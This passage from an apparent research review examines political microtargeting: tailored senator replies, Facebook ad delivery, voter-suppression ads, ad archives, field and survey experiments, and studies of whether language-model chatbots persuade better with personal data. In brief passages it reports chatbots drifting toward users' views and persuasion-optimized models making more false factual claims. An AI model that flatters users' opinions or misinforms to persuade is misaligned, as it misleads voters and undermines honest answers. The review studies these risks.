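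The experiment covered only one issue, and many senators had done something on it that each side could like. Malhotra suspects that Congress's procedures make this easier, since a senator can vote for a bill and also vote against ending the filibuster that blocks it. The survey participants also hadn't written to a senator about immigration, and people who cared enough to write might read the reply more carefully.

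Still, this is the closest precedent for chatbots, because a constituent asks a question and gets a private answer. It also suggests that a test of chatbots could miss tailoring if it checked only whether the stated position changed, since that check would have found no problem with most senators' replies. The senators knew just one thing about each writer. "Imagine that they are given all the data," Malhotra told Chipman, thinking of campaign databases. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation is in a similar position.

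### When the platform chooses the audience

Two groups can also see different messages without any campaign planning it. An advertiser on Facebook sets the limits of an audience, such as women and men over 30 in Bavaria. Meta, which owns Facebook, then uses an algorithm to choose which of those people see the ad.

*Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) examined the delivery of 81,549 ads in the 2021 German election. The ads cost 9.8 million euros and appeared on users' screens more than 1.1 billion times. About 72 percent used some form of targeting beyond age, gender and place. Parties more often listed groups to exclude than groups to include, which left Meta a good deal of freedom to choose who saw the ads.

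Bär and colleagues compared the ages and genders each party targeted with those its ads reached. Every party reached a younger audience than it had targeted, except the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which generally reached an older one. The intended and actual ages typically differed by 4.6 to 6.4 years. Every party except the Greens reached fewer women than intended. The AfD reached 12.9 percent more men than it had targeted, while the Greens reached 5 percent more women and 8 percent fewer men.

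A party could run one ad about childcare and another about motorways with the same targeting settings, and the first might still go mostly to women and the second mostly to men. Anyone who looked only at the two audiences would suspect that the party had chosen them deliberately.

One euro also bought some parties more views than others, averaging 36 for the Greens, 182 for the FDP and 203 for the AfD. Bär and colleagues conclude that the algorithm favored populist parties. But some of the gap probably comes from the parties' own choices, because ads that excluded more groups also got fewer views per euro. The FDP also did nearly as well as the AfD, though it isn't a populist party in the usual sense. An American comparison offers better evidence that the algorithm affects prices, because it used the same ad for both audiences. *Investigating the Meta ad delivery algorithm with Dutch political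 parties* reports that earlier researchers found that showing a liberal ad to liberals cost almost half as much as showing it to conservatives.

Meta reports the actual audience only by age and gender, so the German data can't show whether the algorithm also sorted people by their politics. The data also don't show why the skew arose. Women may cost more to reach because other advertisers want to reach them too.

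This is a useful precedent for assistants that drift toward their users' views, since in both cases a system built for another purpose produces political differences that nobody asked for. But Meta's algorithm only distributes ads that people have written, whereas a chatbot also writes the message. The algorithm can show voters contradictory claims from a party only if the party supplied both claims.

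### Ads that told people not to vote

Some ads in the 2016 US election were meant to discourage people from voting. Young Mie Kim of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and three colleagues published a study of these ads in PNAS in 2026. According to On Wisconsin's *How Ads Suppress Voter Turnout*, they had recruited more than 10,000 volunteers before the election to install an app that logged every ad the volunteers saw in the last six weeks of the campaign. The team then matched these logs and a survey with official voting records, so it didn't have to rely on people's memory of whether they had voted.

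The most common message suggested that boycotting the election would send politicians the strongest signal. Others promoted third-party candidates to split the vote, or falsely told people they could vote by text message. Nonwhite users in hotly contested states received four times as many of these ads as their white neighbors. Many of the ads came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation, which used search terms such as "Martin Luther King Jr." to find its audience. None of the buyers had filed reports with the Federal Election Commission.

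*Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who saw the ads were 1.9 percent less likely to vote than people who didn't. The drop was about 14 percent among nonwhite voters in battleground-state counties with large minority populations. To get these figures, the researchers used entropy balancing, which gives some people in the comparison group more weight than others until the two groups match on traits such as age, income, education and ideology. The pattern held whether the comparison group had seen ordinary political ads or none.

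This was not a randomized experiment, and the team advises caution about cause and effect. Its main defense is that users choose which accounts to follow but not which ads they see. That removes one kind of bias, but Facebook's algorithm doesn't show ads at random. If it tended to show boycott ads to people who were already losing interest in the election, they would have voted less anyway, and matching them on age or income would only partly correct for this. A 14 percent drop is also a very large effect for some ads in a feed.

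The national estimate looks even less reliable. According to On Wisconsin, the ads may have kept about 4.7 million people from voting. That is 1.9 percent of roughly 247 million, about the number of adults in the United States at the time, so the estimate seems to apply the effect to nearly every adult, whether or not they saw an ad.

The study gives much firmer evidence about who received the ads than about how the ads affected them. It is also more an example of targeting than of tailoring. A call to boycott the election would have been just as misleading if everyone had seen it, but journalists and election officials could have responded sooner.

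### What ad archives leave out

In its report on the German election, Meta (2021) described its ad library as fully transparent and said that anyone could look up which ads had run, who had seen them and what they had cost. That summer, the British campaign group HOPE not hate (2021) found that the library gave the basic age, gender and location of the people who had seen an ad, but not how the advertiser had chosen them, and listed the cost of individual ads only as a range. Data that volunteers donated to ZDF Magazin Royale showed that thousands of ads were missing from the library, including some by parties and ministries, and Facebook replied that "no system is perfect", according to PPC Land.

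An archive can also be wrong about the ads it contains. Who Targets Me warned on its *Demographics* page for the 2025 German election that Meta's data showed no age targeting even though parties were using it. A platform also has to recognize that an ad is political. Facebook hadn't recognized most of the Exxon ads as political, so it published no spending figures for them. After The Markup asked about the ads, Facebook removed some that Exxon should have labeled as political.

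The number of variants is just as hard to establish. Bär and colleagues counted each purchase as a separate ad, even when the text and picture were the same, while the Mainz team counted originals and versions separately. Neither count measures how many different claims a party made. To find that out, someone has to read and compare the ads, which is possible only for ads in the archive. Ad libraries don't include letters, phone calls or private messages, so none would have contained the senators' replies, which are the best evidence of tailoring in this record.

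Few people look at these archives. Meta reported that more than 125,000 users from Germany opened the library in the three months before the election, or about one for every 500 of the country's over 60 million eligible voters. Titova's proposed remedy, publishing every message so that voters can see what others heard, therefore depends almost entirely on journalists and researchers who read the ads for everyone else.

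Their access has since worsened in Europe. Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU in October 2025, and a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expected at least six months without any systematic public record of online political ads. Until then, researchers had to rely on what advertisers reported about themselves. Of 65 campaigns that the commentary's author tracked in a Dutch election, 22 didn't report which media they had used.

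## Experiments with tailored campaign messages

Campaign records can't show whether a tailored message wins more support than an ordinary one, because campaigns write to people they expect to agree with them, who might have responded favorably whatever the message said. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to messages. In surveys, they have found that matching an ad to its viewer can make it considerably more persuasive. In real elections, the effects of online ads are often too small to detect, and a message that reaches someone it wasn't meant for can reduce support for the candidate.

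The messages in these experiments differed in topic, emphasis or argument, but none of the experiments had a campaign make contradictory promises. The results therefore concern only the first three levels of tailoring.

### What a matched ad gains

A fair test of targeting has to compare it with the best a campaign can do without personal data. Such a campaign would try several ads on a sample of voters and show everyone the one that works best, as many campaigns already do. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed 146 experiments in which 51 US campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people.

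In the first stage of their study, Tappin and colleagues surveyed more than 23,000 people online about either the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 or a universal basic income. A control group got only basic information about the policy, while each of the other groups watched a different video ad about it. A machine-learning model then used the results to estimate which ad would work best on each kind of viewer.

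In the second stage, more than 5,000 people saw no ad, a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad the model picked for them. The model used one to four characteristics of each person, such as party, age or moral values. The researchers found that the ads it picked had a 70 percent advantage over the single best ad, and that one characteristic was enough to get it.

A made-up example shows what 70 percent can mean in percentage points. Suppose ad A raises support for a policy by 4 points among Democrats and has no effect on Republicans, while ad B raises it by 1 point among Democrats and 2.8 among Republicans. If the two groups are equally large, ad A raises support by 2 points on average and ad B by 1.9, so a campaign without personal data would show everyone ad A. A campaign that knows each viewer's party would show ad A to Democrats and ad B to Republicans, raising support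 by 3.4 points on average. That is 70 percent more than 2 points, but only 1.4 extra supporters for every 100 viewers.

The example also suggests why a second characteristic may add nothing. Knowing voters' ages helps only if young and old Democrats respond best to different ads. Even if they do, the campaign has to identify the best ad for each age group from fewer people, so a weaker ad can more easily score highest by luck.

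The limit may also come partly from the supply of ads. A campaign with a fixed set of videos may have none that suits a young, religious Democrat, but a chatbot could write something for that person. But a limited supply can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and Margetts found in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that messages GPT-4 had tailored were no more persuasive than its best untailored ones.

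The advantage reported as 70 percent also differed substantially between the two policies, according to MIT News, and was smaller still in a second experiment on a less common campaign situation. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that real campaigns would also struggle to collect the data. A company that sells widgets can keep improving its targeting because it finds out who bought one, but a campaign rarely finds out whether an ad changed someone's vote.

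*Does Microtargeting Work?* by Jacobs-Harukawa reports more dramatic results from a similar experiment, run six days before the 2020 presidential election. It used five attack ads that Donald Trump's campaign had run against Joe Biden. One warned that Biden would take people's guns, and another blamed Barack Obama and Biden for wars and for neglecting veterans. The first 1,500 participants each saw one of the five ads at random. Jacobs-Harukawa then used their answers to model how nine characteristics, including age, race, income and ideology, affected the response to each ad. The next 900 participants each saw the ad that the model predicted would make them like Biden least.

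On average, targeting made no difference, but it seemed to matter for people who identified with neither party and hadn't voted yet. Compared with a random ad, the targeted ad raised the share of this group who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and lowered the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points.

These numbers come from only 586 people. Jacobs-Harukawa compared three outcomes in three partisan groups, and only two of the nine differences were statistically significant, both in the same group and on closely related questions. The result for voting intention was no longer significant under a different statistical method. Another weakness is that the two sets of participants took the survey one after the other, although the switch took less than an hour and checks found no systematic difference between them.

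The baseline was also easier to beat than Tappin's, because a random ad should do worse than the best one. This may matter less than it seems, since Jacobs-Harukawa deliberately chose five ads so that none was likely to beat all the others, and the model kept using all five. Jacobs-Harukawa attributes 98 percent of the effect on these voters to better matching and almost none to showing the stronger ads more often.

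Jacobs-Harukawa calculates that a 7.1-point drop among unaligned voters would have changed the result in Arizona, where these voters made up 35 percent of those registered and Biden won by 0.3 points. The calculation assumes that an effect measured immediately after one ad would last until people voted, and that the campaign could get the right ad to them.

### What happens in real elections

People who take a survey have agreed to watch the ad, but Facebook users can scroll past it. *The Conditional Effects of Microtargeted Facebook Advertisements on Voter Turnout* (Haenschen, 2022) tested ads on Facebook during the 2018 midterm elections in Texas. Progress Texas, a progressive nonprofit, picked out 871,479 young registered voters in ten urban and suburban counties who seemed unlikely to vote. Haenschen randomly assigned 40,000 of them to each of four series of ads, about abortion rights,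 health care, immigration and gun control, and the rest to a control group. Facebook displayed the ads more than two million times over seven weeks, and Haenschen then checked voter records to see who had voted.

Turnout among people assigned to any of the ads was 0.04 percentage points lower than in the control group, which is effectively no difference. The only combination of message and place that clearly worked was abortion-rights ads in closely contested congressional districts, which raised turnout by 1.66 points, mainly among women. The campaign assigned 6,164 people in those districts to these ads, so the gain comes to about 100 extra voters out of the 160,000 people it targeted overall. Haenschen told Northeastern University (2022) that a campaign can't spend $1 million on Facebook ads and expect turnout "to magically skyrocket".

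In one sense this result supports targeting, because a campaign that had known it in advance could have sent abortion-rights ads to women in those four districts and saved the rest of its money. But Progress Texas had worked on all four issues for years and still didn't know which would bring people to the polls.

Haenschen also found that the average ad reached only about 35 percent of the people on its list. If the whole effect in the contested districts came from people who saw the ads, they became 4.3 to 4.8 percentage points more likely to vote, which is about what door-to-door canvassing achieves. Haenschen treats this as an upper limit, because Facebook tends to show political ads to people who already agree with them. A chatbot wouldn't lose two-thirds of its audience this way, since its users have asked a question and will probably read the answer.

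Other field experiments have had similar results. Also in 2018, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly chose which Florida ZIP codes got a Democratic-leaning group's ads on Facebook and Instagram. Users saw the ads more than 1.1 million times, and the Democratic vote share changed by an estimated −0.04 points. This estimate is much less precise than the Texas one, and the data would still fit an effect of 1.5 points in either direction.

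*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an entire program of social media ads against Trump in 2020. The program cost $8.9 million and ran for eight months, and the experiment covered two million persuadable voters in five battleground states. The paper concluded that even a large digital campaign probably has only a modest effect on which side's supporters turn out. The most favorable evidence in Haenschen's review comes from Germany, where one party's Facebook and Google ads appeared to raise its vote share by 0.7 points, although this could easily have been chance.

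For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to recruit 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They removed all political ads from the feeds of a random subset for six weeks before the 2020 election. For another group on Facebook, they removed only "list-targeted" ads, which advertisers aim using data they supply, such as a list of names. These made up 62 percent of the political ads that ordinary users in the study saw, and by one definition 90 percent of the ads from presidential campaigns.

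Neither change had a detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarization. Allcott and colleagues report ruling out turnout effects above 0.0069 "percentage points", but this must be a proportion, or about 0.7 percentage points, because a study of this size couldn't measure turnout that precisely. The only hint of an effect on votes was that Trump did slightly better among people who had only the list-targeted ads removed. The researchers suspect this was due to chance, because removing all political ads had no such effect.

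The participants were volunteers, and the experiment covered only the end of a polarized race that the media followed closely. It also tested targeting as campaigns actually used it, which was mostly for purposes other than persuasion. Democrats mainly saw Democratic ads and Republicans mainly saw Republican ones, while independents saw the fewest political ads. Of the presidential ads on Facebook, 46 percent asked for donations and only 26 percent tried to persuade. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the effect on unaligned voters that Jacobs-Harukawa reported, because the campaigns weren't concentrating on those voters.

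A relative gain only multiplies the effect an ad already has. Suppose a campaign aims an ad at 1,000 voters and, as in Texas, Facebook shows it to 350 of them. If the best single ad wins over 1 percent of its viewers, the campaign gains 3.5 supporters. With an ad that works 70 percent better, it gains about 6. Targeting therefore adds about 2.5 supporters per 1,000 voters, before accounting for people who forget the ad or see opposing ads. That could matter in a state as close as Arizona in 2020, but in most races the campaign would gain more by showing its ordinary ad to the other 650 people.

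The field experiments also give more reason to doubt the 14 percent drop in turnout that Petrova reported among some voters who saw voter-suppression ads in 2016. But they don't rule it out, because a false instruction to vote by text message could trick someone out of voting in a way that an ordinary ad about health care couldn't.

### When the message reaches the wrong voter

Targeted messages can put off people outside the targeted group. Hersh and Schaffner (2011), in *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, measured this with a fictional candidate for Congress. They presented him to 2,500 Americans as either a Democrat or a Republican, and said he had vowed to "work hard on behalf of" one of four groups: the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to vote for him. The middle-class promise served as the general appeal,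 because most Americans think they are middle class.

The table shows how Williams's rating changed when he courted one of the narrower groups instead of the middle class. The numbers are sums of coefficients from a regression by Hersh and Schaffner, who counted born-again Christians as religious conservatives.

| Williams's party | Group he courted | Change among its members | Change among everyone else |
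|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Religious conservatives | +22.6 | −29.8 |
| Republican | Latinos | +17.5 | −22.2 |
| Republican | Unions | −13.4 | −21.6 |
| Democrat | Religious conservatives | −9.7 | −35.9 |
| Democrat | Latinos | 0.0 | −19.1 |
| Democrat | Unions | +6.4 | −18.3 |

People outside the group liked Williams less in all six cases. Among members, only the Republican's gain with born-again Christians was statistically reliable. The apparent gain with Latinos comes from only about 20 people for each of the eight versions of Williams, since Latinos made up about 7 percent of the sample.

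Hersh and Schaffner suggest that an appeal works when it tells voters something they didn't already assume. Union members may take it for granted that a Democrat is on their side, so the vow tells them nothing new. Born-again Christians may think that only some Republicans share their agenda and want to know whether Williams does. When a Democrat makes the same vow, they may not believe him.

Hersh and Schaffner (2013) reported several such experiments in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*. They concluded that voters rarely prefer a targeted appeal to a general one, and that people who receive a targeted appeal by mistake punish the candidate enough to cancel the gains.

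The penalty is probably smaller in real campaigns. Participants knew nothing about Williams except his party and one blunt promise, so they had to judge him mostly on that promise. Voters usually know more about a real candidate, and real messages are often subtler. For instance, the senators' letters differed only in emphasis.

*Targeted Issue Messages and Voting Behavior* (Endres, 2020) examined whether mistargeted messages backfired, using contact records from Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign combined with surveys and turnout records from two battleground states. The campaign tried to contact people about issues on which they agreed with Romney, but sometimes guessed wrong. Democrats contacted about an issue on which they did agree with him were less likely to support Barack Obama and more likely to vote for Romney or stay home. Messages about issues on which they disagreed with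 him had little effect on how they voted. Republicans hardly responded to either kind of message.

Endres's study wasn't a randomized experiment. Democrats who agree with a Republican on some issue are probably easier to win over with or without a message, which could explain some of the apparent benefit of guessing their views correctly. But Endres found no sign of the heavy losses of support that Williams suffered when his message reached the wrong voters.

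A message that reaches the wrong voters can even help the candidate. In *The Effects of Targeted Campaign Messages on Candidate Evaluations*, Kang (2024) showed 1,137 American adults different sets of messages from a fictional Senate candidate, using material from a real campaign's emails and television ads. People's impressions of the candidate depended on which messages they saw, and Kang concluded that politicians may benefit or suffer when a message reaches someone it wasn't meant for. The candidate might benefit if the message contains something those voters like too. A promise to "represent the interests of Latinos" offers other voters little, but an email to supporters about lower drug prices might please almost anyone.

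A campaign's chatbot would risk the same penalty if it misjudged a user, but it could detect the mistake from the user's reply and adjust its message. A general assistant probably faces a smaller penalty because it doesn't declare a side, and a user it has misjudged may disagree with the answer without suspecting that the answer was tailored.

### How accurate voter data has to be

Whether a targeted message pays depends on how many of its recipients really belong to the group. Let g be the gain from each member, l the loss from each person outside the group, and e the share of recipients who are outside it. Targeting beats the general message if

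(1 − e) × g > e × l, or e < g / (g + l).

For the Republican Williams and religious conservatives, g is 22.6 and l is 29.8, so the limit is 22.6/52.4, or 43 percent. Born-again Christians made up 32 percent of the sample. If Williams sent the message to everyone, it would be wrong for 68 percent of recipients and his rating would fall by about 13 points on average. His data therefore don't need to be very good, since they only have to bring the error rate down from 68 percent to below 43 percent.

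In *Barack and Mitt, take note* (Yale Alumni Magazine), Hersh estimates that 25 percent of the people campaigns target as Latino don't identify as Latino. If the data on religion were equally accurate, the appeal to religious conservatives would gain about 9.5 points per recipient (0.75 × 22.6 − 0.25 × 29.8).

At the same 25% error rate, the appeal to Latinos lowers the candidate's average rating. In Hersh and Schaffner's later experiments, Latinos rated the candidate about the same whichever message they saw, while other people who saw the Latino message rated him 25 points lower. The average result is 0.75 × 0 − 0.25 × 25, a loss of about 6 points. Latinos would have to like the message 8.3 points better than the general one for the candidate to break even. Because they showed no such preference, perfect data would prevent the loss but produce no gain.

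Only tailored messages sent to the wrong people count as errors in this calculation. If the database fails to identify a religious conservative, that person gets the general message and the campaign misses a chance. A cautious campaign can therefore lower its error rate by sending the tailored message only to people it is almost sure about, though this shrinks the audience.

Voter data can be wrong about basic things. Hersh looked up his own entry in a database that campaigns use, and it listed him as an unmarried Protestant, although he is married and Jewish. In Texas, Haenschen had to drop 9 percent of the original voters from the analysis, mostly because they had moved to another county. Others were no longer registered or were matched to the wrong person in the new file.

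The commercial scores that predict behavior can also be far off. In the Texas data, the scores gave these voters an average 18 percent chance of voting without encouragement, but about 45 percent of the control group voted. A campaign could still use such scores if they ranked people roughly correctly, and in Texas people with higher scores voted more often. The error would matter more to a campaign that relied on the numbers themselves, for example to decide how many people needed a reminder.

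A chatbot may have better information, because users often mention their church or union. It will still make mistakes, for example when a student asks for arguments against a policy they support. But if only 5 percent of recipients were outside the targeted group, the Republican appeal to religious conservatives would gain 20 points per recipient instead of 9.5. The fear of offending people outside it would then restrain a campaign much less. Hersh and Schaffner considered it a legitimate concern for democracy that campaigns could make specific claims to narrow groups without other voters penalizing them.

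### Warnings and training

If tailoring works because people don't notice it, pointing it out should weaken it. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested this in three studies with 1,767 participants in total. They matched real political ads from Facebook in the UK to one personality trait, openness to experience. A language model scored the text of each ad for how well it would appeal to people with high or low openness. All participants were in the top or bottom 30 percent on this trait, so it was clear which ads suited them.

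Each participant rated 15 ads without pictures or advertisers' names. Ten matched the participant's personality and five didn't. Five of the matching ads came with a popup, which participants had to close before continuing. In the later studies, the popup told them that the ad seemed "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably the result of psychological microtargeting. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

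| Study | Non-matching ads | Matching ads | Matching ads with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (666 people) | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Second (432 people) | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| Third (669 people) | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The matching ads did better in all three studies, and the warning removed little of their advantage. The warning's effect was statistically significant only in the third study, and Carrella and colleagues describe it as practically equivalent to zero in all three.

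That description is a little too strong. They treated any effect of up to 0.126 points as negligible, but they estimated the advantage from matching at only 0.15 to 0.22 points. A warning could therefore remove over half of the advantage and still count as having a negligible effect. In the third study, the warning removed an estimated 0.063 of the 0.171 points, or more than a third. The evidence better supports the title's claim that warnings don't eliminate the advantage than the stronger claim that warnings have no effect.

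The advantage was also small, and it was over ads that suited the opposite personality, which should be easier to beat than the best general ad. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) called the effects "rather small" in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which reports an earlier set of experiments with the same method. They estimated that a perfect match, rather than a typical one, would lift the ratings of about 2,500 people in every 100,000 above the middle of the scale.

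Both teams asked people how persuasive they found an ad, without checking whether it changed their minds. This is a particular problem when testing a warning, because someone may recognize that an ad suits them very well and distrust it for that reason. Carrella and colleagues note that a warning might reduce clicks and shares even if the ratings stay the same. A warning might also work as a recommendation, because people often like content that suits them. The participants had less reason to object than most Facebook users, since they knew that the match came from a personality survey they had filled in.

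People can learn to recognize targeted ads. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) describes two online experiments with 828 participants. Some filled in a short questionnaire about one of their own personality traits, and afterward they were up to 26 percentage points better at identifying the ads that targeted them. The questionnaire helped even when they got no feedback on their answers, whereas reading a description of the trait didn't, so the improvement seems to have come from thinking about themselves. But as Carrella and colleagues point out, the experiments measured only whether people noticed the targeting, and people who notice it may still find the ad convincing.

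A label on a chatbot's answer saying "personalized for you" would resemble the popup, and users might well take it as a sign of quality. It might help more to tell them what the speaker wants, since voters in the Vienna experiment did better when they knew which side the interest group was on. An assistant that has no side but tends to agree with users could similarly tell them so. The questionnaire is harder to adapt because it drew people's attention to the one trait the advertiser was using, whereas a chatbot's answer could depend on anything the user has told it.

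## Experiments on whether AI persuades better when it knows the user

In the largest experiment so far, an AI with personal data about its users was less than half a percentage point more persuasive than an AI without it. Smaller experiments have found effects ranging from none to large.

In most of these experiments, researchers give an AI a position to argue for, such as keeping the penny in circulation, and ask participants how much they agree with it. Some participants then talk to an AI that knows their age, politics or opinions, and others to an AI that doesn't. Afterward, they all say again how much they agree. Because the researchers assign participants at random and both AIs argue for the same position, any difference in how far the two groups' opinions move should come from the personal data.

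### Tailored messages

The first experiments used single messages. In *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) used a web application that inserted people's survey answers about themselves into GPT-4's instructions. GPT-4 then immediately wrote each person a message about one of four political issues. The messages changed opinions among the 8,587 participants, but tailoring did not make them detectably more persuasive overall.

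Hackenburg suggested two explanations. Tailoring a text may be a weak strategy, or GPT-4 may have been bad at it. Language models at the time couldn't reliably reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic groups, and a model that can't predict what religious 61-year-old men think about a policy will have difficulty picking the right argument for one of them. Hackenburg also thought tailoring might help more in a long conversation, where a model has more chances to use information about the user.

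Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's own opinion. Its messages and conversations mostly moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and moved willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the AI's position by a similar amount. A message that drew on the participant's traits and beliefs was not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

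The researchers could reliably detect differences of about 2 points. Tappin and colleagues reported a 70 percent gain for matched video ads. A gain of that size would be about 2 points here, so the researchers would probably have noticed it, but they could easily have missed a gain of 30 percent.

Argyle and colleagues also had a second model summarize each message's main argument in one sentence. The tailored and generic messages differed noticeably, but their summaries largely overlapped. GPT-4 had apparently made much the same argument to everyone but presented it differently.

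Other early results favored tailoring. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) cite four studies in which messages that ChatGPT wrote to fit people's psychological profiles beat other messages. The tailored messages included ads for extraverts and appeals for climate action that stressed fairness or loyalty. But in the first three studies, the alternative was a message written for a different kind of person, which should be easier to beat than a good general one. The fourth study included generic ads, but only for consumer products. People who saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip, while tailoring an ad for sneakers made no reliable difference.

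### Tailored conversations

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive comes from live debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, recruited 820 Americans to debate online against GPT-4 or another participant. Each pair debated one of 30 propositions, with sides assigned at random, for about ten minutes of opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions. In some debates, GPT-4 or one of the humans could see the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

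People who debated GPT-4 when it had data about them had 81.7 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than people who debated a human without such data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that 81.7 percent more people changed their minds. If half of the people who debated a human ended up above some point on the agreement scale, about 65 percent of those who debated GPT-4 with data would. For GPT-4 without data, the figure would be about 55 percent, and that difference from humans could easily be due to chance.

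But the 81.7 percent combines the effects of two changes, replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving it data about the other person. To isolate the effect of the data, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without it. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives about 50 percent higher odds with the data. Each version had only 150 debates, and a rough calculation puts this difference near the border of statistical significance. Humans didn't become significantly more persuasive when they had the same data.

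Comparisons between AI and humans can't settle whether AI persuades better when it knows the user. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between the two. Only one of its 12 estimates involved personal data, and it came from the debates by Salvi's team.

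A much larger study tested whether data about the user helps a chatbot that is already trying hard to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. The preprint lists 76,977 participants, while *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a set of reading notes on the version published in Science, lists 42,357. The results below are from the preprint. Participants could stop after two turns, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

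The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. They told the model how strongly the participant agreed with the position and what reasons the participant had given. They also trained models on earlier conversations and the participants' opinions, reasons and nine facts about them, such as age and party. Finally, they used similar data to train a reward model, a second model that picks from a dozen or more possible replies the one it predicts will be most persuasive. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

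The table compares this with the other things the researchers varied.

| What changed | Compared with | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data about the participant | No personal data | 0.43 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | The same models without it | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | The smaller amount | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Instruction only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
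| Reward model added to open models | The same models without it | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 | GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 | A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |

With only the basic instruction to be persuasive, the models moved opinions by 8.34 points. Personal data added 0.43 points, which made them about 5 percent more persuasive. That is a much smaller gain than in the experiment with video ads. One possible reason is that even a chatbot that starts with no data can respond to the user's objections. The 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds to a conversation, not everything a chatbot gains by adapting to the user.

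If adapting to the user helps, conversations should persuade better than single messages, but the evidence conflicts. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive, while Argyle and colleagues found them no more persuasive than a single generic message. The conversations in the Argyle experiments had six turns and took a few minutes at most, so length may explain part of the disagreement. The two teams also used different models.

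The table shows a smaller role for training than summaries of the study suggest. Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots* calls training and prompting the dominant levers. This holds for the open models, but on commercial models the reward model increased persuasiveness hardly more than personal data did. The two versions of GPT-4o differed widely, which shows that a developer's own training can matter a great deal, though OpenAI doesn't disclose what it changed.

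### Facts, true and false

The chatbots seem to have been persuasive because of how much information they offered. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own moral values. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, a technique that campaigners use on doorsteps, both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

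Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. With so few strategies, the strength of this relationship is very uncertain, and the number of claims may partly be a proxy for something else, such as how confident the model sounded. But the reward model made the open models both more persuasive and more likely to make factual claims, which fits the same pattern.

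Many of these claims were wrong. The team fact-checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. A model that has to produce 25 claims may run out of ones it knows well and start making things up, so the finding doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts.

In Titova's model, a campaign can win with selective truths because voters know it can't lie. The British participants had no guarantee that the chatbots were truthful, but the chatbots still shifted their views. A campaign that sought only the most persuasive chatbot could therefore end up with one that misinforms voters, even if nobody told the chatbot to lie and it had no data about the voters.

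The changes in opinion also lasted. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

### Wrong guesses, friendly answers and hidden sensors

Experiments from 2026 give some idea of how personalization can go wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested social media posts that asked Americans to donate to cancer charities. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person. An older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. Humans wrote half the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

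In the first study, with 658 people, correctly personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly personalized posts reduced donations. In the second, with 642 people, correctly personalized posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus, generic ones 11.1 percent and wrongly personalized ones 11.0 percent. The gain from correct personalization was about a quarter of a cent. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies, so its writing can't explain why the gain appeared only in the second. But the human writers were new, and each wrote for people like themselves.

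Participants also rated how persuasive the posts were on a seven-point scale. In the second study, GPT-4.5's posts scored 4.94 when generic, 4.93 when tailored to the reader and 4.55 when tailored to someone else, so by this measure even accurate personalization didn't help. Wrong personalization didn't significantly lower the ratings of human-written posts. Perhaps GPT-4.5 relied more on stereotypes, which would be easier to notice when they don't fit. A real system would rarely get everything about a person wrong at once, so the usual drop is probably smaller.

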